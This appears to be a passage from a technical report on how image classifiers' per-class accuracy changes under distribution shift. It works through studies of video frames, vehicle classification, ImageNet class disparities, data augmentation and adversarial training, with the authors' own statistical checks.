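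One of the two datasets has 1,109 groups in 30 classes, or about 37 per class. The other has 2,030 groups in 22 classes, but only four show zebras. Shankar and colleagues compared the classifier's answer on each group's chosen frame with its worst answer on the neighbouring frames, so one error among about twenty frames counts as a failure of the whole group.

The best classifier, a ResNet-152 trained further on video frames, correctly classified 84.8% of the chosen frames in the first dataset, but only 70.2% when each was scored by its worst neighbouring frame. In their per-class analysis, Shankar and colleagues report an overall drop of 14.4 points and a median per-class drop of 14.0. They conclude that the drop is spread over most classes, although a few, such as lions and monkeys, are particularly hard. In the second dataset, the overall drop was 8.9 points and the median per-class drop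 was 6.7, so the typical class lost less than the overall figure, and some larger or more fragile classes lost more.

The choice of measure partly explains this even spread. The score takes the worst of about twenty frames, so it falls for nearly any class on which the classifier sometimes changes its answer, and it can almost never rise. A test on ordinary new photographs would show some classes improving by luck. The measure also makes the drop look large. Shankar and colleagues cite an earlier study of video frames in which the best classifiers lost only about 3 points on frames up to 0.3 seconds away, although nobody had checked those frames by eye.

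The appropriate measure depends on how the system uses its classifications. If a car combines its readings of a sign over a second, it can ignore one bad frame, so the average over frames is more relevant. The worst frame is more relevant if a single wrong reading can trigger braking or acceleration.

### A vehicle classifier at new sites

Padmanaban and Feng (2026), in *An Open-Source Two-Stage Computer Vision Pipeline for Fine-Grained Vehicle Classification*, give full confusion matrices for both their source and target data, so readers can compare the results for each class. Their system identifies the type of vehicle overtaking a cyclist. A detector finds the vehicles in a video frame, and a vision transformer, a neural network that processes an image as a grid of patches, assigns each vehicle to one of six classes. If the transformer's top score is below 0.60, the system returns "unknown"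 instead.

The source data are 3,805 overtaking events beside a bicycle lane in Ann Arbor, Michigan, in October 2022. The target data are 311 events from two trips in the summer of 2023. Other researchers recorded these in different places with a specially equipped bicycle. Padmanaban and Feng did not retrain the classifier or adjust its threshold for the new data. Its training images included 1,918 vehicles cut out of the Ann Arbor footage, so it was already fitted to that street and camera. Any overlap between those vehicles and the test events would also inflate the Ann Arbor scores.

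Their main measure for each class is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and per-class accuracy:

F1 = 2 × precision × per-class accuracy / (precision + per-class accuracy)

In the table, an abstention counts against per-class accuracy, as it does in the study.

| Class | Ann Arbor: right / wrong / abstained | New sites: right / wrong / abstained | Per-class accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger car | 1,284 / 54 / 78 | 107 / 10 / 9 | 91% to 85% | 0.94 to 0.90 |
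| SUV | 1,916 / 35 / 33 | 116 / 4 / 3 | 97% to 94% | 0.97 to 0.93 |
| Pickup truck | 200 / 14 / 3 | 26 / 0 / 1 | 92% to 96% | 0.94 to 0.96 |
| Minivan | 115 / 8 / 3 | 9 / 3 / 4 | 91% to 56% | 0.91 to 0.72 |
| Large van | 49 / 2 / 1 | 8 / 0 / 1 | 94% to 89% | 0.92 to 0.94 |
| Commercial truck | 7 / 3 / 0 | 10 / 0 / 0 | 70% to 100% | 0.82 to 1.00 |

Overall accuracy fell from 94% to 89%, and most of the F1 scores changed little. The exception was "minivan", whose F1 fell by 19 points. Its per-class accuracy fell by 35 points, but its precision rose from 0.91 to 1.00 because all nine of the system's "minivan" answers at the new sites were right. F1 combines the two measures, so it understates the drop in per-class accuracy.

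There were only 16 minivans at the new sites, but the exact confidence intervals for minivan accuracy, about 85% to 96% in Ann Arbor and 30% to 80% at the new sites, do not overlap. Minivans were almost certainly harder to classify at the new sites, but the sample is too small to tell whether accuracy there is 40% or 75%.

Padmanaban and Feng attribute the minivan's decline "almost entirely" to abstention, which rose from 2.4% to 25.0%, and consider this the intended effect of the abstention rule. The counts only partly support this. The rate of wrong labels also rose, from 8 in 126 (6%) to 3 in 16 (19%). Of the 35 points of lost accuracy, about 23 come from extra abstentions and 12 from extra wrong labels. At the Ann Arbor rates, the probability of four or more abstentions in 16 is less than 0.1%, while the probability of three or more wrong labels is about 8%. The rise in abstention is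 therefore well established, but the underlying rate of wrong labels may or may not have risen.

The F1 score for passenger cars changed little, but the system mistook a larger share of them for SUVs, rising from 3.2% (45 of 1,416) in Ann Arbor to 7.9% (10 of 126) at the new sites. At the old rate, ten or more such errors among 126 cars would occur less than 1% of the time. This was already the most common error in Ann Arbor, so a careful tester could have listed it in advance as one to check. The error also matters because Padmanaban and Feng want to measure how often cyclists encounter SUVs, which earlier research links to a higher risk of fatal injury than passenger cars. A car labelled as an SUV adds a false encounter to that count, whereas an abstention leaves the vehicle uncounted.

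The precision of "SUV" fell from 97% to 91%, partly because SUVs were 40% of the vehicles at the new sites, compared with 52% in Ann Arbor. With the new mix of vehicles and the old error rates, precision would have been about 95%, so the change in class frequencies accounts for roughly 2 of the 6 points and the changed error rates account for the rest.

The samples for the two classes of largest vehicles were small. Large vans had only 9 events at the new sites, and 8 right out of 9 has an exact confidence interval from 52% to nearly 100%. Commercial trucks had 10 events at each location, so their apparent improvement from 70% to 100% is a difference of only three trucks. Padmanaban and Feng warn against drawing conclusions from either class. They also excluded events in which the detector found no vehicle, so the table shows the classifier's performance only when it receives a usable box,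 and the whole system would do somewhat worse.

### Rare classes and new places

The class-balanced average of the six vehicle classes fell by 2.4 points, from 89.2% to 86.8%. Without the ten trucks, it fell by 8.9 points, from 93.0% to 84.1%. Plain accuracy fell by 5.1 points and hardly depends on the trucks.

Wildlife researchers often face this problem. They use camera traps, which take a photograph when something moves in front of them, and most cameras photograph a few species often and many species rarely. The iWildCam dataset tests classifiers on camera-trap photographs from locations that are not in the training data. The background and the mix of species both vary from camera to camera.

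In a made-up example, a classifier is tested on photographs of 960 deer, 20 lynx and 20 otters from one set of cameras and labels 912, 10 and 2 of them correctly. Its plain accuracy is 92.4%, but its class-balanced average is 51.7%. On photographs from a second set of cameras, with the same numbers of animals, it still labels 912 deer correctly but only 4 lynx and no otters. Plain accuracy barely changes, to 91.6%, while the class-balanced average falls to 38.3%. A biologist who wants to know whether lynx have returned to a valley needs the class-balanced average or, better still, the accuracy on lynx alone. However, the class-balanced average is noisier because, with only 20 otters, each otter photograph changes it by 1.7 points but changes plain accuracy by only 0.1.

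Dollar Street shows household objects in homes around the world and records each household's income, and GeoDE contains everyday objects that people photographed in six world regions. With such collections, a tester can score each class separately by region. A stove or a toothbrush may be easy to classify in one region and hard in another, which a single score for the class would hide. However, scoring by region leaves fewer images for each score. A class with 120 images split evenly across six regions has only 20 in each, and a perfect score on 20 images is compatible with an error rate of up to 14%.

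### Telling a general loss from a concentrated one

Even a shift that makes every image equally harder lowers accuracy more in some classes than in others, so a larger drop in one class does not by itself show that the shift affects that class's images more than others. A class with 99% accuracy has many images that are easy enough for the classifier to recognise even when they get a little harder, while a class with 60% accuracy has many borderline images that it may then misclassify.

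The creators of ImageNetV2 offer a simple model that can make this precise. Each image has a difficulty, each classifier has a skill, and the chance of a right answer is Φ(skill − difficulty), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They use the model to illustrate why the scores of different classifiers fall along a line, and they do not claim that it is the true explanation. The same arithmetic also works for classes. If a shift makes the images of every class harder by the same amount, and the spread of difficulty within each class stays the same, then every class obeys

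Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) − d

with the same d. The function Φ⁻¹ turns an accuracy into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 97.7% becomes about 2. The best classifier's fall on ImageNetV2, from 82.9% to 72.2%, corresponds to a d of 0.36. With this d, a class at 99% falls to 97.5%, a class at 90% falls to 82%, and a class at 60% falls to 46%. The losses range from 1.5 to 14 points although the shift treats all three classes alike.

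ObjectNet's wide range of class scores is therefore weaker evidence of concentrated failure than it seems. Suppose that ResNet-152 had an average accuracy of about 75% on the shared classes in ImageNet. A fall to 29% corresponds to a d of 1.23, which would lower one class from 95% to 66% and another from 50% to 11%. Much of the spread between drills and French presses could have existed before the shift. Checking this requires each class's accuracy on both test sets. The different gains from cropping are better evidence that the clutter in ObjectNet harms some classes more than others, because cropping removes the surroundings but keeps the same objects.

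Both sets of scores are available for the vehicle classifier, whose fall in overall accuracy corresponds to a d of 0.33. If all classes shared that d, accuracy at the new sites would be 84% for passenger cars, 93% for SUVs and 85% for minivans. The observed figures were 85%, 94% and 56%. The close match for cars and SUVs is not very surprising, because they made up 80% of the events and so largely determined the overall fall. For minivans, a classifier with a true accuracy of 85% would get nine or fewer of the 16 events right only about 0.6% of the time, and the chance of so poor a fit in at least one of the six classes is no more than about 4%. These probabilities are probably too low, because the calculation treats the 16 events as independent although they come from only two trips. Still, someone who knew only the overall accuracy at the new sites would have predicted accuracy for the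 two common classes to within about one percentage point and overestimated it for minivans by nearly 30.

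## Why some classes fail and others hold

The minivans lost far more accuracy than a uniform rise in difficulty would cause, so the new sites may have affected them in a way specific to that class. A shift may make images of one class look more like another class, while making images of that other class easier to recognise.

### Margin and direction

Suppose a classifier separates two classes by a single feature, such as the brightness of one part of the image. For class A, the feature follows the normal distribution N(−2, 1), which has mean −2 and standard deviation 1. For class B, it follows N(2, 1). The classifier predicts A when the feature is below 0 and B when it is above 0. The table gives the error rates on the source data and after three different shifts.

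| Condition | Errors in A | Errors in B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 2.3% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Feature rises by 1 in every image | 15.9% | 0.1% | 8.0% |
| Feature falls by 1 in every image | 0.1% | 15.9% | 8.0% |
| Standard deviation doubles | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Both classes have the same accuracy on the source data, so source accuracy doesn't show which one will fail. When the feature rises by 1, A's images move towards the boundary and B's move away from it. The drop in accuracy also depends on the margin, which is the class's distance from the boundary. If A's mean had been −3, the same rise would have increased its error rate only from 0.1% to 2.3%.

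After the rise, moving the boundary to 1 would return both classes to a 2.3% error rate. No boundary would do this after the standard deviation doubles, because the two distributions then overlap too much. The two failures also produce different confusion matrices. After the rise, the classifier often labels A's images "B" but rarely labels B's images "A". If both classes are equally common, the precision of "A" is 99.8% and that of "B" is 86%. After the doubling, both mistakes are equally common. The original snow test resembles the rise, with 38 "30" signs read as "80" and only 3 "80" signs read as "30".

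A class with neighbours on both sides is more vulnerable to shift. Suppose three classes have means of −4, 0 and 4, with boundaries at −2 and 2. The middle class's error rate rises from 4.6% on the source data to 16.0% after a shift of 1 in either direction, while each outer class's error rate rises under only one of the two shifts.

### Rare classes and hard classes

A class may have a small margin because the classifier saw few training examples of it. ImageNet has nearly 1,000 training images for each class, so it is a good place to check for other reasons. In *Classes Are Not Equal*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) still found large differences in accuracy between its classes. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network, averaged 77.8% accuracy, but scored 100% on ostriches and only 16% on the class "screen".

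With 50 test images per class, chance does not explain the lowest or the highest class scores. A score of 8 out of 50 has an exact 95% confidence interval of 7% to 29%. If every class had a true accuracy of 77.8%, the chance of any of the 1,000 classes scoring 100% would be less than 1%. Better networks still had the problem. A vision transformer with an average accuracy of 83.6% scored 20% on one class.

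Cui and colleagues then looked for the part of the network responsible. Most of a network's layers turn an image into a long list of numbers, called its representation. The final layer has a list of weights for each class. To compute a class's score, it multiplies the representation by that class's weights entry by entry and adds up the results. A class can do badly because its weights are poor, or because its images have representations much like those of other classes. In the two-class model, poor weights correspond to a misplaced boundary, and similar representations correspond to overlapping distributions.

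Part of the problem on the long-tailed version of ImageNet was that the network had larger weights for common classes than for rare ones. When Cui and colleagues retrained only the final layer, sampling every class equally often, the weights became more even and accuracy on the rare classes rose.

On the balanced ImageNet, the final layer's weights were already about equally large for every class. Cui and colleagues tried two replacements for this layer. The first gave each test image the most common label among the 20 training images with the most similar representations. The second had fixed weights, equally large for every class and at the same angle to each other, and they trained the rest of the network around it. Large differences in performance between classes remained in both experiments, which is good evidence that the final layer is not their main source on balanced data. But the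 test images were like those in training, so these results do not rule out a misplaced boundary between classes after a shift.

Similar representations also need an explanation. Cui and colleagues found that images of the hard classes had more varied representations than images of the easy ones, and they suggest that hard classes appear in more complex scenes that overlap with those of other classes. They also point to a relation that holds when training has converged:

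probability given to a class on its own images + probability given to it on all other images = number of training images in the class

If a class has 1,000 training images and attracts a total probability of 200 from other classes' images, only 800 remains for its own images, an average of 0.8 each. Cui and colleagues argue that these false positives overwhelm the learning of hard classes. The relation does not prove this, because it shows only that the two quantities must add up to a fixed total, not which causes the other.

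The comparison of long-tailed and balanced data suggests that precision can help explain why a class has low accuracy. In the long-tailed data, the network favoured common classes, so rare classes attracted few false positives. In the balanced data, hard classes attracted many. Low per-class accuracy with high precision therefore fits either a rare class or a shift that causes errors mainly in one direction, while low values of both fit a class that overlaps with its neighbours. In the snow test, the "30" sign fitted the first pattern, with a per-class accuracy of 60% and a precision of 95%. To tell rarity from a directional shift, an engineer could check the confusion matrix for the source data, where a rare class should already show one-way errors.

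### Similar classes

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (2020), Benz, Zhang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes have equal numbers of training images. Cats and dogs had the lowest accuracies, and the network labelled cats as dogs about as often as it labelled dogs as cats. In CIFAR-100, which has 20 groups of five related classes, most errors stayed within a group. For instance, the network confused classes of people with each other but almost never with reptiles.

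Benz and colleagues found that networks with different designs had nearly the same weak classes. They compared the networks' per-class accuracies using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns, and got values above 0.93 for every pair of designs on CIFAR-10 and above 0.88 on ImageNet. They conclude that the cause lies in the data rather than the design. However, all the networks were tested on the same images, so a class that happened to have unusually hard test images would look weak for every network.

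In *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2023), Peychev, Müller and colleagues used a program to sort the errors of 962 models by likely cause. To identify confusions between similar classes, they defined 161 groups of classes that an untrained person might mix up, such as French horn and cornet. These confusions made up to 88% of the errors on organisms, but at most 50% of the errors on human-made objects.

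These results show only a correlation between how similar two classes are and how often networks confuse them. A more direct test would be to remove dogs from the label set, retrain the network and measure how much accuracy on cats improves. Even that result would need careful interpretation, because classification is easier with fewer classes anyway.

### Ambiguous and wrong labels

Some errors are faults in the test rather than in the classifier. Roughly a fifth of ImageNet's images show more than one kind of object but have only one label, so a classifier can be marked wrong for naming an object that is in the image, as with ObjectNet's banana on a table. Peychev and colleagues found that missing labels of this kind accounted for up to 60% of a model's apparent errors.

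Some classes also overlap by definition. ImageNet has a class "tusker", an animal with tusks, as well as classes for African and Indian elephants. Peychev and colleagues accept "tusker" as a correct answer for an African elephant, but they do not accept the reverse, because a tusker could be a boar. They also cite an expert review of 676 answers marked wrong from two strong models. In 298 cases, or 44%, the model's answer was right, the image was ambiguous, or the official label was wrong or problematic.

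Bad labels affect some classes more than others. When Cui and colleagues scored ResNet-50 with revised labels that allow several answers per image, the accuracy of the worst class rose from 16% to 45%. The network stayed the same, so the gain must come from the changed test. The labels' creators also discarded 3,163 images on which their annotators disagreed, which may explain part of the gain. An accuracy of 45% is still very low, so bad labels cannot explain the whole gap between the best and worst classes.

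Wrong labels in the training set could also make the classifier itself worse, and re-scoring its results cannot correct that. Peychev and colleagues note that nobody has cleaned ImageNet's much larger training set as thoroughly as its test set. A safety engineer should therefore be careful about dismissing an error because the label was ambiguous. If the road-sign classifier's training data contained many "30" signs labelled "80", any misreadings that resulted would still be dangerous on the road.

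### Spurious features

A network may also learn to recognise a class by something that usually accompanies it. To find errors caused by this, Peychev and colleagues listed 1,019 pairs of classes that often appear together in images. They attributed an error to a spurious correlation when the class the model predicted was paired with that of an object in the image. In one case, a model labelled a picture of a ski mask and mountains as "ski", though it contained no skis.

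By this measure, spurious correlations accounted for up to 15% of the best models' errors on artifacts, and the share rose with accuracy. For organisms, the share was much smaller and did not rise with accuracy. None of the 962 models is newer than 2023, so applying this trend to current classifiers is an extrapolation.

The 15% is also uncertain because the program can't observe why a model gave its answer. Peychev and colleagues compared the program with human experts on 378 errors by one large vision transformer. The experts attributed 52 errors to spurious correlations and the program attributed 31, but they agreed on only 7. Agreement was much better for confusions between similar classes, where the experts counted 242 errors, the program counted 224, and 192 were in both sets. The program checks the less severe explanations first, so it attributes an error to similar classes even when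 a spurious correlation would also fit. The finding that confusion between similar classes affects organisms more is therefore much better supported than any exact figure for spurious features.

Changing the images gives better evidence about what a network uses. In *What do neural networks learn in image classification?*, Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) did this with spatial frequencies. Any image is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies form broad areas of light and dark, and high frequencies form fine detail. The researchers first trained networks on four artificial datasets. In each, one class contained frequencies from only a single band, which differed between datasets. The network always learned this class first, whether its band was low or high. Since they chose the bands, the experiment shows that networks quickly learn to use whatever makes a class distinctive in the training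 data.

They then trained a small network, ResNet-18, on ten ImageNet classes. For each class, they removed one frequency at a time from its images and measured how much worse the network did. They kept the 5% of frequencies that mattered most for the class, deleted the rest from all the test images, and tested the network again.

| Class | Per-class accuracy, full images | Per-class accuracy, 5% of frequencies | Other images given this label, full images | Other images given this label, 5% of frequencies |
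|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 96% | 80% | 0.2% | 11.8% |
| Container ship | 94% | 54% | 1.3% | 18.9% |
| Siamese cat | 98% | 80% | 0.7% | 3.6% |
| Golden retriever | 90% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |

A few frequencies were often enough for the network to classify zebras and container ships correctly, but they also led it to give those labels to many images of other things. Wang and colleagues call this a frequency shortcut. The filtering shows that these frequencies can trigger the label, but not that the network ignores everything else in a full image. Zebra stripes are not a spurious feature in the strict sense, since they come close to defining the animal. But stripes can appear elsewhere, and the network confidently labelled a person in zebra-print clothes "zebra".

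Wang and colleagues also tested whether shortcuts matter under distribution shift. They collected 70 images for each of ten related classes, in styles such as paintings, sketches and toys. For example, they replaced zebras with horses and counted "zebra" as the correct answer. ResNet-18 gave that answer for only 2 of the 70 horses (3%), compared with an average of 37% correct across the ten classes. This is consistent with a network that relies on stripes, but it is a strange test of failure because a classifier should not label a horse as a zebra. The new images also differ from the originals in both artistic style and the kind of animal. Comparing painted zebras with painted horses would separate the two changes.

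They also claim that shortcuts make networks look more robust than they are when the new images contain the shortcut feature. As evidence, they cite above-average results for fishing vessels, which replaced container ships, and tabby cats, which replaced Siamese cats. The claim is plausible, but the tabby cat results do not support it. Five of the six networks scored above their own average on fishing vessels, but five scored below it on tabby cats. The paper gives the sixth network 49.1% on tabby cats and an average of 48.7%, but 49.1% is not a possible score on 70 images. The other figures in the row imply 47.1%, which is also below average.

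### Pose and setting

Training photographs may show a class in only a few poses or places. To find out which differences go with errors, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-X*, had trained annotators compare each of ImageNet's 50,000 standard test images with three typical images of the same class. The annotators marked which of 16 factors differed, including pose, background, lighting and texture. For the analysis of errors, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues kept only the main factor for each image and calculated an error ratio:

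error ratio = error rate on images with this factor / error rate on all images

A vision transformer with 84% accuracy misclassified roughly a third of images with unusual texture, objects blocked by other objects, or unusual subtypes of a class. Its error rates for these three groups were 2.02 to 2.11 times its overall rate of 16%. The factors associated with errors also varied by kind of object. Errors on snakes and vessels were associated with blocked views, and errors on dogs with unusual breeds and the presence of other objects.

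The same model had a ratio below 1 for pose, but pose may still matter. An image has pose as its main factor only if nothing else about it is more unusual, so these may be fairly ordinary images. ImageNet also contains few extreme poses, such as upside-down buses. All these ratios are correlations, and a blocked object may be hard to classify for other reasons, such as a cluttered scene. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that ImageNet's original labels were less accurate for the same factors that the models handled poorly, so label errors may explain part of the pattern.

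Pose strongly affects accuracy when researchers rotate the object themselves. In *Progress and Limitations of Deep Networks to Recognize Objects in Unusual Poses*, Abbas and Deny used 3D models of 17 objects, including a jeep, a cannon and a park bench. They rotated each object around one axis at a time and placed it on three backgrounds, which gave 27,540 images. They tested 38 networks. On average, accuracy was 29.5 points lower for unusual poses than for objects within 10 degrees of upright, and the drops ranged from 14.5 to 45.5 points. Accuracy was lowest at about 90 degrees.

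Abbas and Deny rotated each object against the same background, so the rotation caused the loss of accuracy. They chose objects that ResNet-50 already classified well when upright, which shows that a class can score well in normal poses and still lose accuracy when rotated. Some of the errors may be unavoidable, since a jeep seen from below could be almost any car. Others are harder to excuse, as when the best network confused a cannon with a harp.

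The background also affected accuracy, but differently for weaker and stronger networks. Weaker networks did better when the object rotated against an upright background, whereas the best networks did better when the whole image rotated. The best networks also improved when a plain grey background replaced the natural one. Abbas and Deny suggest that an upright background helps the weaker networks, while its mismatch with the rotated object lowers the accuracy of the stronger ones.

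Combining changes lowered accuracy further. When Abbas and Deny rotated the objects around all three axes and also made them smaller, accuracy fell by 24.5 to 78.2 points. For most networks, they could predict the combined accuracy fairly well by multiplying the accuracies under each change alone. For example, if a network scores 80% on rotated objects and 70% on small ones, its predicted accuracy on small, rotated objects is 56%. A safety case based on separate tests of each condition could miss this loss.

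The study gives weaker evidence that narrow training data cause the failures. Networks trained on hundreds of millions of images usually lost less accuracy, but they also differed in size and training method. The smaller of two networks trained on the same 300 million images did no better than many networks trained on far fewer. An experiment that varied only the range of poses in the training data would give a clearer answer.

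It is also unclear how far the results apply to particular classes. The reported drops are averages over all 17 objects, and each object is a single 3D model, so hundreds of pictures of one jeep are little evidence about jeeps in general. In a further test on videos that people filmed while walking around real objects from ten classes, accuracy averaged only 5.2 points lower than on the same classes in ImageNetV2. ObjectNet, which shows real objects in random rotations and rooms, is a harder test, but its photographs also differ from ImageNet's in other ways.

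### Corrupted images

Synthetic corruptions let researchers apply several shifts to the same images and see whether the same classes fail each time. Benz and colleagues tested a network on CIFAR-10 images with added noise, blur, frost, fog and other changes. Its average accuracy fell from 93.7% on clean images to 41.6% under the worst corruption. Cats were the weakest class on clean images, but dogs were the weakest under most corruptions, by a wide margin under frost and pixelation.

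The network already confused cats and dogs more than any other pair, so the two-class model offers a natural explanation. The margin between them is small, and the direction of the shift determines which class loses accuracy. Benz and colleagues did not test this explanation. If it is right, the most confused pair is a more stable warning sign than the lowest-scoring class.

Under Gaussian noise, which randomly changes the brightness of each pixel, the frog class in CIFAR-10 by contrast scored much higher than the other classes, but only because the network also labeled many noisy images of other things "frog". A classifier that always answered "frog" would have 100% accuracy on frogs. High accuracy on one class under a shift is therefore a good sign only if precision for that class is also high.

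### Which failures would return

Whether a class with low accuracy in snow will also have low accuracy in fog depends on the cause. The experiments support some explanations better than others.

| Cause | Evidence from changing something | What rests on correlation | Likely result under another shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar classes | Corruption of the same images changed which class was weakest | That similarity causes the confusion | The pair stays weak, but the weaker class may change |
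| Ambiguous or wrong labels | A relabelled test set, with some images removed, raised the worst class from 16% to 45% | That bad training labels harm the same classes | Low scores return if the new test uses the same class definitions |
| Spurious features and texture | A few frequencies were enough to trigger an answer | The share of ordinary errors they cause | Failure returns if the feature disappears or accompanies other classes |
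| Narrow variety of pose or setting | Rotating and shrinking objects lowered accuracy | That narrow training data are responsible | Failure returns whenever unusual poses or settings do |
| Rarity in training | Rebalancing the final layer helped rare classes | How much rarity adds to the loss under shift | The class probably stays weak under most shifts |

The last column is mostly inference, because only Benz and colleagues tracked individual classes across a range of shifts, and those shifts were synthetic corruptions of small images.

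The road-sign classifier's "30" and "80" classes are similar, and in snow nearly all the confusion between them came from misreading "30" as "80". Low sun or a dirty lens could instead cause it to misread "80" as "30". The "80" sign's 97% in snow is therefore weak evidence that the classifier would read it reliably in those conditions, and a careful tester would check both signs again.

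## How training methods move accuracy between classes

When a developer retrains the sign reader to raise its 60% accuracy on snowy "30" signs, its accuracy on other signs also changes and can fall, because all the classes share one network. Researchers have measured these side effects by changing the training while keeping the test images the same.

### Random cropping

Data augmentation alters training images at random, for example by flipping or recolouring them, while keeping their labels. It gives a network more variety to learn from and usually raises average accuracy. Random resized cropping, a very common form, cuts a random rectangle out of each training image and enlarges it to full size. Developers set the smallest share of the image that a crop may cover, usually 8% for ImageNet.

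Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022), in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, lowered this limit in steps from 100% to 8% and trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 20 times at each step. Average accuracy rose, but accuracy on "barn spider" fell from 68% to 46% and on "academic gown" from 62% to 40%. Each fall is equal to 11 of the class's 50 test images. These figures are averages over 20 runs, which rules out a fluke in one training run as the cause. But the two classes are striking examples out of 1,000, so they would probably lose less accuracy on new photographs.

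Balestriero and colleagues also ran a statistical test on each class. For ResNet-50, they found evidence at the 99% level against any improvement from cropping in 26 classes (2.6%). Chance alone would produce at most about 10, so cropping did harm some classes. They found seven such classes for a small vision transformer and none for ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network, so the harm depends partly on the network's design.

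Balestriero and colleagues found that weight decay and dropout, like cropping, raised accuracy on some classes and lowered it on others. Weight decay keeps a network's weights small, and dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, so neither alters the images. Benz and colleagues found that changing the weight decay on CIFAR-10 hardly affected the pattern of per-class accuracies (cosine similarity above 0.97). The two findings may be compatible, because cosine similarity can stay high even when accuracy on one class falls sharply. For example, if 1,000 class accuracies have a standard deviation of 15 points and one class drops by 22 points, the similarity between the old and new patterns is still about 0.999.

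The effect can also carry over to a new task. Balestriero and colleagues froze their ImageNet-trained networks and trained only a new final layer to recognise 10,000 species from iNaturalist. Accuracy on one species was 70% when the original training did not use cropping and 30% when it did. This is again a selected example, but developers commonly reuse pretrained networks and may not know how they were trained.

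### Why one of two related classes loses

Balestriero and colleagues suggested that a crop can remove the evidence for a label. When they gave cropped images to six trained networks, 8% of the image was enough to recognise some classes, while accuracy on others began to fall once the crop covered less than about half. Missing evidence does not seem to be the whole explanation, because the harmed classes lost accuracy about as fast even when they were left uncropped during training.

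Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) offer a better explanation in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*. A small crop from a photograph of a car may show little except a wheel, but its training label is still "car", so the network learns to predict "car" for pictures of wheels. This lowers accuracy for the "wheel" class and precision for the "car" class. Leaving the wheel photographs uncropped does not help, because the misleading crops come from the car photographs.

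Road signs could have the same problem. A crop of a "30" sign that contains only the zero and part of the red ring looks just like the same crop of an "80" sign. Strong cropping would therefore give the classifier nearly identical training images with different labels, and a small imbalance in the training data could determine which label it predicts. Kirichenko and colleagues found some evidence of this effect in ImageNet, where 104 classes have fewer training images than the rest. Of these, 21% were among the classes that cropping harmed most.

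To reduce the harm, Kirichenko and colleagues looked for classes like "car", whose false positives increased most under strong cropping. For each of 50 such classes, they chose the crop limit that minimized the total number of false positives and missed images. All other classes kept the usual limit of 8%. The table compares this method with three alternatives for ResNet-50.

| Cropping during training | All classes | 50 most harmed classes | Other 950 classes |
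|---|---|---|---|
| Usual limit of 8% | 76.8% | 53.9% | 78.0% |
| Milder limit of 60% | 74.7% | 59.1% | 75.5% |
| No cropping for harmed classes | 76.1% | 43.0% | 77.9% |
| Adjusted limit for 50 classes with more false positives | 76.7% | 56.3% | 77.8% |

The adjusted limits recovered 2.4 of the 5.2 points of accuracy that the harmed classes lose under the usual limit compared with the milder one, and lowered average accuracy by only 0.1 points. Leaving the harmed classes' images uncropped made accuracy on those classes much worse. These results support the explanation, but the recovery could be smaller on new images because Kirichenko and colleagues used ImageNet's validation images both to choose the limits and to measure the results.

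Much of the original loss came from ImageNet's labels. When Kirichenko and colleagues scored the networks with revised labels that allow several answers per image, the average loss on the 50 most harmed classes shrank from 5 points to 1. Accuracy on barn spiders was now highest with the strongest cropping, so they were no longer an example of harm. The number of classes that lost more than 4 points fell from 83 to 37, and none lost more than 11. Even 37 may be an overcount, because four points are only two test images, and the researchers measured each loss from the class's best result at any crop limit, which noise tends to inflate.

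About 16% of the confusions that increased in the most affected classes were between classes with nearly the same meaning, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". Another 21% were between objects that often appear together, and 53% were between similar but distinct objects, such as a frying pan and a wok. The remaining 10% were between unrelated classes, such as a bath towel and a pillow. A safety engineer would worry most about the unrelated pairs, because nobody would think to check for them.

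How much cropping is safe depends on the dataset. Angelakis and Rass (2024), in *A data-centric approach to class-specific bias in image data augmentation*, trained ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing. Accuracy on coats fell from 86% to almost zero when they shortened each side of the training images by 43%, which leaves about a third of the area. Accuracy on sandals peaked at 99.4% when they shortened each side by 36%. Images this small contain little detail, so these figures do not apply to large photographs.

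Angelakis and Rass report that a vision transformer was more robust to cropping or responded differently. However, Kirichenko and colleagues found that cropping harmed similar classes in their small transformer and in ResNet-50, so choosing a newer design is not a reliable remedy. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) shows that augmentation methods that combine two training images into one also affect classes unevenly.

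### Adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered slightly to make a classifier fail. In adversarial training, a program searches for the small change to each training image that most increases the network's error, and the network then trains on the altered image. This makes the network harder to fool with adversarial examples but usually lowers its accuracy on unaltered images.

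Benz and colleagues compared adversarially trained networks with ordinary ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Both kinds of network were weak on mostly the same classes, but the differences between classes were usually larger after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, cats were much more vulnerable than the other classes. A developer who used this training to make a system safer could therefore make it worse on the class where it was already weakest.

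Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, derive how adversarial robustness affects each class's accuracy in a simple case. They assume two classes whose features follow normal distributions with the same covariance, unlimited training data, and a linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. When both classes are equally common, making the classifier robust lowers its accuracy on both. When one class is rarer, the accuracy gap between the classes also widens.

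Their numerical example has 52 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1. Four strong features have a mean of 1 in the rare class and −1 in the common class, and 48 weak ones have means of 0.5 and −0.5. The common class is about 7.4 times as frequent, and an attacker can shift every feature by up to 0.75. On images that nobody has attacked, the rare class has these error rates:

ordinary classifier: Φ(0.25 − 4) = 0.009%

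robust classifier: Φ(2 − 2) = 50%

In each formula, the number after the minus sign measures how well the features separate the classes, and the number before it is the shift of the threshold towards the rare class. The attacker can reverse the weak features, so the robust classifier ignores them, which reduces the separation from 4 to 2. Even a strong feature has a mean of 0.25 after the worst attack. With so little reliable evidence, the classifier relies more on class frequency, and the threshold shift grows from 0.25 to 2. The classifier gets half of the rare class wrong, but the common class's error rate stays at about 0.003%, and overall accuracy is 94%.

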